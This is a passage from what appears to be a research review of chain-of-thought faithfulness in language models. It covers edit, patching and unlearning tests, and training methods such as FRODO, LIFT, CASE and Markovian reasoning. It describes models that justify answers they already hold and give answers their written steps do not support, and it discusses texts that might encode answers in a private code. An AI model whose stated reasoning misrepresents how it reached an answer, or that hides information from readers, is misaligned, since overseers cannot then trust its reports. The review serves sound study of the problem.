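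When the researchers changed the result of the last addition, the model copied the new number into "So the sum is" only about half the time. They conclude that in the other half it had reached the answer independently of the text. The evidence doesn't establish this, because "541 + 5" was still on the page and the model could have added those numbers again.

Their appendix shows how misleading such single changes can be. The table shows how often the model wrote 641 instead of 541, or the equivalent for other sums.

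| Number changed | Matching new result |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The final answer behaved the same way. Changing only the last mention of the sum in the reasoning text never affected the answer, but changing the last two mentions together affected it 99.2% of the time. Testing the last mention alone would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on it. The 39.3% therefore doesn't estimate how many steps the model uses.

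After an edit, the model often gave substantial probability to both the old number and the new one, which shows that a step can also be partly used. But with two other prompts, and with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, most steps came out near 0% or 100%.

The researchers then let the model continue the text after an error. They sorted 60 continuations from only five sums by hand, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort all 3,072.

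| Type | What the model does | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that leads back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Works towards a wrong sum but gives the right one | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the researchers changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500 in the working for 252 + 175. The model continued with "− 325", a step this sum would not normally need, and arrived at the correct answer, 427. It could choose 325 only if it had access to the answer from somewhere other than the written working. In an override, the working for 148 + 753 led to 601, but the model wrote the correct answer, 901.

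Kang and colleagues regard correction and follow-through as signs that the model reasons with its text, and recovery and override as signs that it justifies an answer it already has. Lanham and colleagues' measure, which checks only whether the final answer changes, would group corrections with recoveries and overrides. Even a correction is ambiguous, because the model may have detected either that 112 + 100 is not 812 or that 812 leads away from an answer it has already computed.

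### Attention that moves away from the edit

The frequent corrections suggested that the model detects edits and then relies on other information. To test this, Kang and colleagues returned to the step where the model adds the tens, such as 511 + 30 = 541. They ran the model on 20 other unedited sums and recorded its attention weights in each run. They then changed a number in each of the 256 sums and forced the model to use the attention weights from one of the recorded runs.

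| Attention during the test | Matching new result |
|---|---|
| Free to adapt to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen to the pattern from undisturbed sums | 73.3% |
| Frozen to the pattern from other edited sums | 14.7% |

The model followed the edited number more than three times as often when its attention was frozen to the undisturbed pattern. Disruption from freezing is unlikely to explain this, because freezing attention to the pattern from edited sums had no such effect (last row). A better explanation is that an edit makes the model rely less on the changed number and more on other sources. If so, the ordinary test measures reliance that the edit has already reduced. In an undisturbed run, the model probably relies on that number much more than 21.1% suggests.

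A patching experiment on the same step supports this. The researchers replaced the number's hidden states with those of a different number, one layer at a time. Patches between layers 5 and 19 usually made the model write the result that matched the new number, but earlier or later patches usually left the result unchanged. They suggest that the early layers mark a number as suspect, so a number patched in after those layers isn't marked. Here patching found more dependence than text editing, the reverse of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's result, so neither method consistently gives the higher figure.

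It is unclear what the mark consists of. Subtracting a vector associated with backtracking from the hidden states raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, as if this had removed some doubt. But on average, the hidden states of edited numbers did not point in the vector's direction more than those of unedited numbers.

The attention result also has exceptions. Freezing attention in its undisturbed pattern generally raised the rate at other steps, but doing so lowered the rate when the model copied the sum into "So the sum is". This step draws on many sources of the original answer, and Kang and colleagues suspect that attention patterns borrowed from other sums interfere more with the model's use of the edited number than with its use of those sources. The evidence comes mainly from one step of an easy task in one model. It shows that an edit can change the mechanism it is meant to measure, but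 not how often this happens elsewhere.

### The line that states the answer

Tests can also exaggerate a step's importance. Garcia gave models worked solutions from GSM8K and corrupted the first, middle or last third by swapping operators and adding one to numbers. The solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third also changes the stated answer. Garcia repeated the test after replacing that line with a neutral sentence. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy.

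| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third caused a drop of 76 percentage points with the answer line and 4 without it, a nineteenfold difference. The ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95, because the 95% confidence interval for the smaller drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The last third seems to be the only part that matters when the answer line is included. When it isn't, the middle third matters most, though no part matters much.

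In a related experiment, the same model answered 95% of questions correctly when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was right, and 40% when the reasoning was right but the answer line was wrong (the conflicting-answer test). The table gives results for larger models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Model | Gave the right answer | Gave the wrong answer from the last line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 98% |
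| Qwen 2.5-7B | 41% | 59% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

The effect has almost vanished by 32 billion parameters. That model could answer only 30% of the questions without any reasoning text, so it probably used the reasoning steps for most of the others. The wording and position of the wrong answer also matter. With a more emphatic wrong line, Qwen 2.5-7B got no questions right. Garcia counts all of its answers as following the wrong line, but 70% of them had a stray minus sign. When the wrong answer appeared in a header before the question instead of in the last line, the same model gave it only 2% of the time.

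A model that has worked out 647 step by step can reasonably copy it from the last line, so copying isn't in itself a failure of reasoning. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through writing its own texts, and found that fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right were available after the first step. The earlier steps therefore seem to matter while the model is writing. A test that supplies a finished text measures how the model reads the steps, which may be quite different from how it uses them as it writes.

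Garcia proposes three controls for studies that corrupt reasoning text:

- Measure question-only accuracy, and check that the text raises accuracy clearly above it.
- Report where the text states the final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report every result.

If the texts always state the answer in the same place, the test should also be run without that statement. But the sentence that replaces it can also change the model's answer. One replacement, which mentioned verifying the computation, made Qwen 2.5-7B give the correct number with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases.

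The question-only control matters mainly when corrupting a step has no effect. If the model instead switches to exactly the answer the edit implies, it has used the text, whether or not it needed the text to answer.

### The reasoning horizon

These controls can be applied to a claim about the position of reasoning steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the text, after which steps have little effect on the answer or even harm it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on word problems, bracket matching and logic puzzles about made-up creatures.

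Their measure starts from the margin m, the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The effect of corrupting a step is the percentage of this margin that disappears:

effect = 100 × (m with the original text − m with the corrupted text) / |m with the original text|

The horizon is the step with the largest average effect, leaving out the first step.

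| Task | Total steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so no text follows it that could be superfluous.

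The design comes closest to meeting the control on position, since the researchers corrupted up to five different steps in each text. They don't report question-only accuracy, which is particularly important here because Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right and became more confident in the correct answer when its text was corrupted. It may have answered from the question alone.

Ye and colleagues also did not control for where the text states the answer. After corrupting a step, they deleted everything that followed, but they compared the result with the complete original text. In their sample word problem, the last step calculates the final amount, 9 × 2 = 18. Corrupting an earlier step therefore removes both a correct step and the line containing the answer. They acknowledge the related problem that a small effect could mean either that the model hardly uses the step or that the preceding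 steps were already sufficient.

Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this by cutting the text at the same point in both versions, so that only the step differs. Without such a comparison, the experiment doesn't establish a horizon at 70–85%. Late steps may still be superfluous in many texts, but Scalena and colleagues' measurements suggest this, not the experiment.

### Consistency or faithfulness?

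Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more generally that most faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs fit together. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but these tests only change the input and look at the output. A faithful model should be consistent, but a consistent model might produce its explanations and its answers by separate processes that happen to agree.

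They ran several of the tests on the same models and questions to show how little the tests have in common. The table gives the share of 100 examples that were faithful according to each test. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | What counts as faithful | Llama 2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer | Answer stays the same, or the text mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
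| Reword the text | Answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
| Cut the text short | Answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replace the text with dots | Answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Add a mistake | Answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Insert words into the question | Answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was barely better than chance at this task, and its answers hardly changed when the reasoning text was altered. It therefore passes the tests that reward a stable answer and fails those that require a change, but neither result is evidence about its reasoning.

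Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, which uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They accept that this, too, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, since two processes can use the same words in different ways.

One reply is that the tests disagree partly because some check whether the text is an accurate report and others check whether the answer depends on it. The objection is weaker for dependence, which concerns only inputs and outputs. Changing the text is the right way to test it, provided that the change doesn't alter the mechanism. The objection does apply to accurate reporting, and so to causal faithfulness, which requires both accurate reporting and dependence.

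Deleting a fact from the reasoning text doesn't delete it from the model's weights, so the model can still recall it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model instead of the text in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained the model to make one reasoning step less probable, then asked the question again without any reasoning text. If the answer changed for at least one step, they counted the original reasoning as faithful.

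They compared unlearning with planting a mistake in the reasoning text, using four models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3-8B on school science questions from ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed the answer 39.6% of the time and a planted mistake did so 16.2% of the time. When unlearning changed an answer, the model's new reasoning text also argued for a different answer in 67–94% of cases, depending on the model and task. This suggests that unlearning had removed knowledge and not just particular wording.

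Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound, because unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the answer. But the score can also be too high, because unlearning a step can change the answer by accident. In one combination they tested, unlearning a step changed 3.9% of the answers to unrelated questions. A text has about five steps, so if each has a 3.9% chance of changing the answer by accident, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.961⁵ ≈ 18% of texts. That is well below the score of 68.6% for that combination, but not negligible. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, so one accidental change counts for less.

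A more basic limitation is that the model answers without reasoning text in this test. The result therefore shows that the steps express knowledge the model also uses when it writes nothing, but it can't show that writing them helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava note that the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it leaves out the questions on which the text changed the answer.

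### What a sound test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses the 604 in its working for 204 + 443. The researcher should change it to a number that implies a definite new result, such as 704, and then let the model write the rest of the text, including the answer. The researcher should score the next step and the answer separately, and put cases where the model explicitly corrects the changed number in their own category.

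Testers should change each copy of 604 alone and then all of them together. If only the joint change has an effect, the model uses the number but can get it from more than one place. The comparison text should be the same length and end at the same point. Repeated runs without an edit show how often the answer changes by chance, and editing a number that the calculation doesn't need shows how disruptive edits are in general.

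It also helps to include sums that the model can't do without writing, because an answer that stays the same after an edit is more informative on those sums. A researcher with access to the model's internals can check whether its attention shifts after the edit, and repeat the test with attention frozen. Freezing and patching also have flaws, so a result is most convincing when several methods produce it.

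For closed models, researchers usually have only the text. They can still show that a step matters by changing it and getting the new answer they predicted. If the answer stays the same, they can't tell whether the model doesn't use the step or normally uses it but has learned to ignore it when it looks wrong.

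## Can models be trained or built so that their steps carry the answer?

Getting a model to use its written steps requires changing the model or the procedure around it. For the steps to be causally faithful, each one must affect the later steps that build on it, and the steps must affect the answer. Researchers have mostly tried to make the steps affect the answer. Their methods range from putting examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, to having something other than the model do the final calculation.

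### Examples, imitation and steering

One of the simplest remedies is to have the model revise its own reasoning. In *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each step affects the next step and the answer. If a rating is too low, the model rewrites the step in the role of a subject expert. They call the ratings causal effects, but the ratings are only the model's estimates, because the procedure never changes a step to test its effect. The rewriting may correct mistakes, but it does nothing to make the model rely on the corrected steps. Basu and Chakraborty found that asking a model to justify every step barely changed how much its answer depended on those steps.

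Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried three stronger remedies. They scored each text with a version of Lanham and colleagues' truncation test that uses the probability of the final answer. A text scores high if that answer becomes probable only towards the end.

They first gave each model worked examples in the prompt, chosen from high-scoring reasoning it had written for other questions. This raised the faithfulness scores of Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on most of the question sets, but accuracy often fell.

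Next they fine-tuned models on such texts. The table gives the average score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with accuracy in brackets. The margins of error are about 0.03 for the scores and 5 percentage points for accuracy.

| Fine-tuned on | AQuA (algebra) | LogiQA (logic) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 (60%) | 0.40 (47%) | 0.30 (64%) |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 0.65 (60%) | 0.38 (38%) | 0.35 (83%) |
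| All of its own texts | 0.62 (57%) | 0.49 (46%) | 0.29 (65%) |
| Its highest-scoring texts | 0.62 (58%) | 0.51 (43%) | 0.32 (63%) |
| Its highest-scoring texts, from ten attempts per question | 0.64 (58%) | 0.51 (45%) | 0.35 (62%) |

The gain is clear only on LogiQA, and most of it came from training on the model's own texts without selection. On TruthfulQA, training on bare answers raised the score as much as training on the best texts did. Fine-tuning also raised Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA but lowered its accuracy by about 20%.

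The last remedy the researchers tried was steering. They trained a probe for each attention head in Llama-3-8B to predict from the question whether the model's text would score above the median. They then shifted the outputs of the two, four or eight heads with the best probes in the directions the probes had found. Neither accuracy nor the score improved significantly, and the best settings differed between question sets.

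"Hardness" here describes how three kinds of method performed on three models, and later methods have done better. The word does not refer to a theorem that no efficient method can exist, which is what it often means in mathematics and computer science.

Imitation probably achieved so little because choosing high-scoring texts partly means choosing hard questions. If a network can't answer a question without writing, its text will score high almost regardless of what the steps contain. The probes may also have learned to recognise hard questions. In addition, correct steps usually precede the correct answer in ordinary training data. A model that copies 647 from its working fits such data as well as one that adds 204 and 443 again, so the training doesn't favour copying.

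### Training on altered steps

Training data can separate the two kinds of model only if they include texts that point to a different answer from the one the question implies. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses such texts, after measuring direct and indirect effects in twelve models. They had GPT-4 alter each question. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon. The indirect effect is the fall in accuracy when a model sees the original question with the reasoning for the altered one. The direct effect is the fall when it sees the altered question with the original reasoning.

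The table gives some of the results in percentage points. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for these models, so the figures measure how they read another model's text.

| Model | StrategyQA: indirect | StrategyQA: direct | GSM8K: indirect | GSM8K: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

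The chat version of Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences, relied much less on its written reasoning steps than the original. Flan-T5, which was trained on examples with written reasoning, relied on its steps more. Paul and colleagues suggest that human feedback discourages faithful reasoning. The Llama comparison is stronger evidence for this than most, because both versions come from the same pretrained network, but the chat version's instruction tuning could also explain some of the difference.

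The indirect effect also tended to shrink as problems got longer. Between two-step and six-step GSM8K problems, it fell from about 66 points to 37.5 for Llama-3-70B and from about 66 to 21 for ChatGPT. A model can also have a low indirect effect without ignoring the text. GPT-4's was only 21 points on GSM8K, partly because it detected errors in the altered steps and wrote correct ones.

Their training method, FRODO, uses two small models. One writes the reasoning and the other reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. The writer learns from pairs of texts produced by GPT-3, in which it should prefer the correct text to one that is irrelevant or leads to another answer. The reader has three training objectives:

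- Give the right answer when the text is correct.
- Give the corresponding wrong answer when the text argues for it.
- Give the right answer a clearly higher score with the correct text than with the altered one.

A reader that looks only at the question can't meet the first two objectives at once, because the same question appears with two different answers.

With a three-billion-parameter reader, the indirect effect on StrategyQA rose from 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning texts to 39.9 with FRODO. On QuaRel, a set of questions about simple physical relationships, it rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Removing the second objective reduced the effect the most, to 34.6 on StrategyQA and 28.7 on QuaRel.

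Higher accuracy may partly explain these gains, because the indirect effect is measured as a drop in accuracy, and a more accurate model's accuracy can drop more. FRODO raised ordinary accuracy on StrategyQA from 65.1% to 82.1%. The indirect effect is about 49% of accuracy both before and after, although the accuracy figures come from runs with different reasoning texts. FRODO also still gives the question to the model that reads the reasoning, and none of its objectives addresses how one step affects the next.

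### Scoring each step

LIFT, first posted as FRIT, works on single steps. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace a step with an irrelevant statement from a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums. They choose a statement from the same general subject as the step but with as different a meaning as possible, and have the model rewrite it in the style of the original. The model then writes the rest of the text again. If a is the original answer, q the question, r the original text and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the text after step i has been replaced, the score is

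sᵢ = ln P(a | q, r) − ln P(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made the original answer e ≈ 2.7 times less likely.

The researchers keep altered texts with scores from 0.5 to 8. The model has usually ignored or corrected the inserted statement when the score is below 0.5, and the text is usually incoherent when the score is above 8. They fine-tune the model on what it wrote after the inserted statement, giving more weight to texts with higher scores. They give the inserted statement itself no weight, so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

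The table compares LIFT with training the same models on final answers only.

| Model and questions | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
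| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

The score rose in every case. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, although Swaroop and colleagues say that accuracy didn't change significantly.

Two measures that the training did not target also improved, one that cuts the text short and one that replaces a step but keeps all later steps fixed. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.75 with later steps fixed, and from 0.58 to 1.33 when the model could rewrite them. The larger rise suggests that steps came to affect the answer partly by changing later steps. Of the training methods described here, LIFT therefore comes closest to meeting both demands, though nobody has directly tested which later steps change and how.

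A higher score isn't always an improvement. One question asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral, and its text includes the facts that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. Before LIFT, replacing any of Qwen3-4B's steps had no effect on its answer, "True". Afterwards, replacing a step with an irrelevant statement made that answer about 20 times less likely. The question practically contains its own answer, so a careful reader would have ignored the irrelevant statement. The score rises with any loss of confidence in the original answer, whether the model has reasoned correctly from the altered step or has merely been confused by it.

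To protect accuracy, the researchers add the true answer to the end of altered texts with high enough scores, but this teaches the model to disregard the text when it leads to a different answer. Removing this part of the training raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.33 to 3.14 but reduced its accuracy from 87% to 39%.

### Rewarding dependence

A developer can also add a measure of how much the answer depends on the steps to the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only the answer, and used two measures to check the result.

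Causal importance compares the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens of the text, pₖ, with its probability after all T tokens:

importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Sufficiency measures whether the text is clear enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete any statement of the answer, give the text to GPT-4o-mini with and without the question, and check whether it reaches the same answer both times. "644 + 3" would pass, but "add the hundreds, then the tens, then the units" would fail because it leaves out the numbers to add.

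Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the model did about as well or better when trained to answer without reasoning. This is consistent with the argument that an outcome reward encourages a model to use its reasoning text only when the text helps.

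Yu and colleagues report two ways to raise both measures. One is a small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning texts before reinforcement learning. The other is adding the measures to the reward. This needed no such texts, and the resulting models were as accurate as models trained on outcomes alone.

The importance reward is high when the model can't give its answer until late in the text, so training might teach it to answer badly whenever someone cuts the text short, without making it use the steps more. The sufficiency reward makes this less of a concern, because the text must still lead another model to a definite answer. Neither reward checks whether one step affects the next.

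*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent and proposes turning measures of faithfulness into training objectives. But once a model has been trained on a measure, a good result on that measure is weaker evidence that its steps are faithful. It is better to test the model with a measure it was not trained on, as Swaroop and colleagues did. Ideally, the test would edit the steps so that they imply a particular new answer.

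### Hiding the question from the answer

A model that can still see the question may keep using it, even after training on altered texts. *CASE* therefore combines training on altered data with a restriction on attention. It uses four sets of training data, which the table illustrates with the running example. The actual data were multiple-choice and true-or-false questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

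| Training set | Question | Reasoning text | Answer | Tokens the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 204 + 443 | 604, 644, 647 | 647 | Text and answer |
| Counterfactual text | 204 + 443 | 704, 744, 747 | 747 | Answer |
| Biased question | 204 + 443, plus a remark that an MIT professor believes the answer is 637 | 604, 644, 647 | 647 | Answer |
| Empty question | Blank | 604, 644, 647 | 647 | Answer |

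The counterfactual set teaches the model to change its answer when the text changes. The biased set teaches it to keep its answer when only the question changes, and the empty set to answer without the question. If z is the question, x the text and y the answer, with z′, x′ and y′ for the altered versions and ∅ for the blank question, the loss for one example from each set is

L = −ln p(x | z) − ln p(y | z, x) − ln p(y′ | z, x′) − ln p(y | z′, x) − ln p(y | ∅, x)

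Only the first term trains the model to write reasoning. If the loss also covered the text in the counterfactual set, the model would learn to write arguments for wrong answers.

The restriction on attention applies when the trained model answers a new question. The model writes its reasoning as usual, but when it starts the answer, the software sets the attention scores between answer tokens and question tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head. The network turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so these weights become exactly zero. In multiple-choice questions, the answer tokens can still attend to the options so that the model can pick one. In true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model needs some of the text to identify the statement it is judging.

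The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They combined four measures into one score between 0 and 1:

score = (dots × truncation × text swap × (1 − question swap))^(1/4)

"Dots" is the share of answers that change when dots replace the text, and "text swap" is the share that change when an argument for another answer replaces it. "Truncation" is Lanham and colleagues' score. "Question swap" is the share of answers that change when a different question appears above the same text, so a low figure is better.

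*CASE* had the highest combined score in all twelve combinations of model and question set, with an average relative improvement of 37% over the best competing method. The competitors included FRODO and one of Ley and colleagues' fine-tuning methods. Average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the most accurate competitor in each combination, so the gain in faithfulness did not noticeably reduce accuracy overall.

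The results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show where the gain came from.

| Version | Accuracy | Dots | Truncation | Text swap | Question swap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| Training only | 88.8% | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 | 0.630 |
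| Both | 86.8% | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 | 0.650 |

The mask alone produced about 94% of the improvement in the combined score, mostly through the first two tests. Those results are hard to interpret once the question is hidden, because when dots replace the text, the model has only the answer options to go on. A model guessing among four options would change its answer about three quarters of the time. The high figures therefore confirm that the mask works, but they don't show that the model makes better use of its steps.

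The question swap is more informative. Putting a different question above the same text changed 32% of the original model's answers, but fewer than 1% after both parts of *CASE* were applied. In the text swap, the original model already followed an argument for another answer 97% of the time. This suggests that the model could already use its text on these questions, and that the main problem was its access to the question when answering.

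In a separate test, the researchers trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average combined score was 0.650 for *CASE* and 0.365 for FRODO, no better than the original models' 0.366. *CASE* has an advantage here because its mask works on any question without having to be learned.

### What the mask leaves open

The hidden states at the positions of the reasoning text are still available to the answer, and the network computed them with the question in view. *CASE* states its guarantee accordingly. If h is the set of those states, masking gives

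p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

This is the definition of faithfulness with the states in place of the words, so any information about the question in the states can still affect the answer.

How much this matters seems to depend on the task. In the question swap on ARC-Challenge, the network computed the states with the different question in its context, and almost no answers changed, so little of that question's influence can have reached the answer through the states. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, *CASE* worsened the question-swap results for two of the three models, raising the share of changed answers from 38% to 48% for Llama and from 20% to 37% for Qwen3-8B.

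In another experiment on StrategyQA, the researchers varied how much of the question they hid from Llama. With no mask, 23% of answers changed in the question swap, compared with 65% when the whole question was masked. They explain that a model is less likely to keep to the right answer when the statement it must judge is hidden. But guessing between true and false would change only about half of the answers. The higher rate may mean that the altered question was affecting the answer through the hidden states, which the model would rely on most when the words alone don't determine the answer.

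That inference is tentative because the measure is noisy. The researchers also tried deleting the question before the model answered, which left only the written reasoning. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the two sets of science questions. Swapping the question still changed around 20% of answers, although the model could no longer see it. Something other than the question, such as random sampling, must have caused those changes.

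*CASE* does not address the links between steps. Its training data are made by altering whole texts, and its tests treat each text as one block, so a model could pass the tests by reading only a last line that states the answer.

### Answering from the text alone

Viteri and colleagues also prevent information from reaching the answer through hidden states. Their model writes up to a fixed number of tokens of reasoning. They then delete the question, recompute all the states, and have the same network predict the answer from the reasoning alone. They call the design Markovian, after processes in which the future depends only on the present state.

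The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

R = ln P(answer | text) − ln P₀(answer | text₀)

P and text come from the model being trained, and P₀ and text₀ come from the frozen copy. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 given text and 0.1 given text₀, the reward is ln 8 ≈ 2.1. The model writes several texts for each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards for the group. Training also adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the answer from the texts it writes.

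The comparison model trained in the same way, except that it could see the question while answering.

| Task | Before training | Answer from the text alone | Answer with the question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
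| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

The restriction lowered scores by about six points on GSM8K and thirteen on MMLU, and by little or nothing elsewhere. The drop on GSM8K may come more from the training procedure than from the restriction. When the researchers left out the part that trains the network to read its own texts, the restricted model reached 62.2%, only a point below the unrestricted one. The restriction itself more plausibly explains the drop on MMLU, since a text of 150 tokens may leave out details of a long question that the model needs to answer it.

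Training changed how the model reasoned when adding fifteen numbers. The original model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total. The trained model added one number at a time, as in 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133. Each line gives a running total that the next line needs, and the network presumably can't add fifteen numbers in one pass, so the earlier steps probably affect the later ones.

The researchers deleted or altered parts of the models' texts to see how much the models relied on them. Averaged over all types of damage, the restricted model lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the unrestricted one on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU. On the sums, the restricted model lost slightly less than the unrestricted one, because both depended heavily on every digit. Changing only digits on GSM8K hurt the restricted model no more than the unrestricted one, so the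 unrestricted model already relied on the numbers in its working about as much as the restricted one did.

### Texts that state or encode the answer

The Markovian reward depends only on how well the text predicts the answer, so a text that just states the answer would also earn it. The model can't copy everything into the text if the text has to be shorter than what it predicts. The researchers set such a limit in a separate experiment, where the model could write 50 tokens to help it predict the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is short enough to copy in full.

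Viteri and colleagues argue that the model can't store the answer in this case because it can't work out the answer while reading the question. That is reasonable for the sum of fifteen numbers, but models can answer many school science questions in a single pass. One of their results on ARC-Challenge is compatible with the model storing the answer. Removing the start of the text hurt the restricted model 44 points more than the unrestricted one, but the difference was only 7 points when the end was removed. If the reasoning built up to its answer, one would expect the end to matter more. The text may name the answer early, or it may begin by repeating the parts of the question that the model needs.

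The text could also hold the answer in a private code, although the penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing discourages this. The researchers tested for codes by giving Llama's texts for GSM8K to other models, including GPT-2, which is far too weak to decipher an elaborate code. As training progressed, the texts became more useful to those models too. This is good evidence against a private code, but it does little to show whether the text stores the answer, because even GPT-2 can copy an answer written in plain words.

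The steps still need not depend on one another, because the model sees the question while it writes each one. It can compute the last line directly from the question, and in that case the earlier steps have no effect. The formal definition of a Markovian model allows a series of states, each produced from the previous one and a new piece of input, but the question-answering experiments used only one text between question and answer. Viteri and colleagues don't claim full faithfulness.

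### Giving the last step to a program

In the most drastic designs, the model doesn't calculate the answer at all. Lyu and colleagues proposed an early one in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where a model translates the question into code or another formal language and a separate program, the solver, runs it. For the running example, the model might write:

- a = 204 + 400
- b = a + 40
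- c = b + 3

If someone changes 400 to 500 in the first line, the solver must return 747. Each line affects the next because the solver has no other source for a and b, and the rules of the language fix what each line means. Between the written program and the answer, the design therefore meets both demands and rules out a private code. A reader can also find decorative steps easily by checking whether any later line uses a given value.

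The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. The model could work out the sum in advance and write c = 647, or choose a formula that leads to an answer it was already likely to give. For this reason, Ley and colleagues object that the method doesn't capture the model's own computation. Swaroop and colleagues doubt that it extends to ordinary problems, since many have no natural formal version. They also point out that Lyu and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy as a sign of faithfulness.

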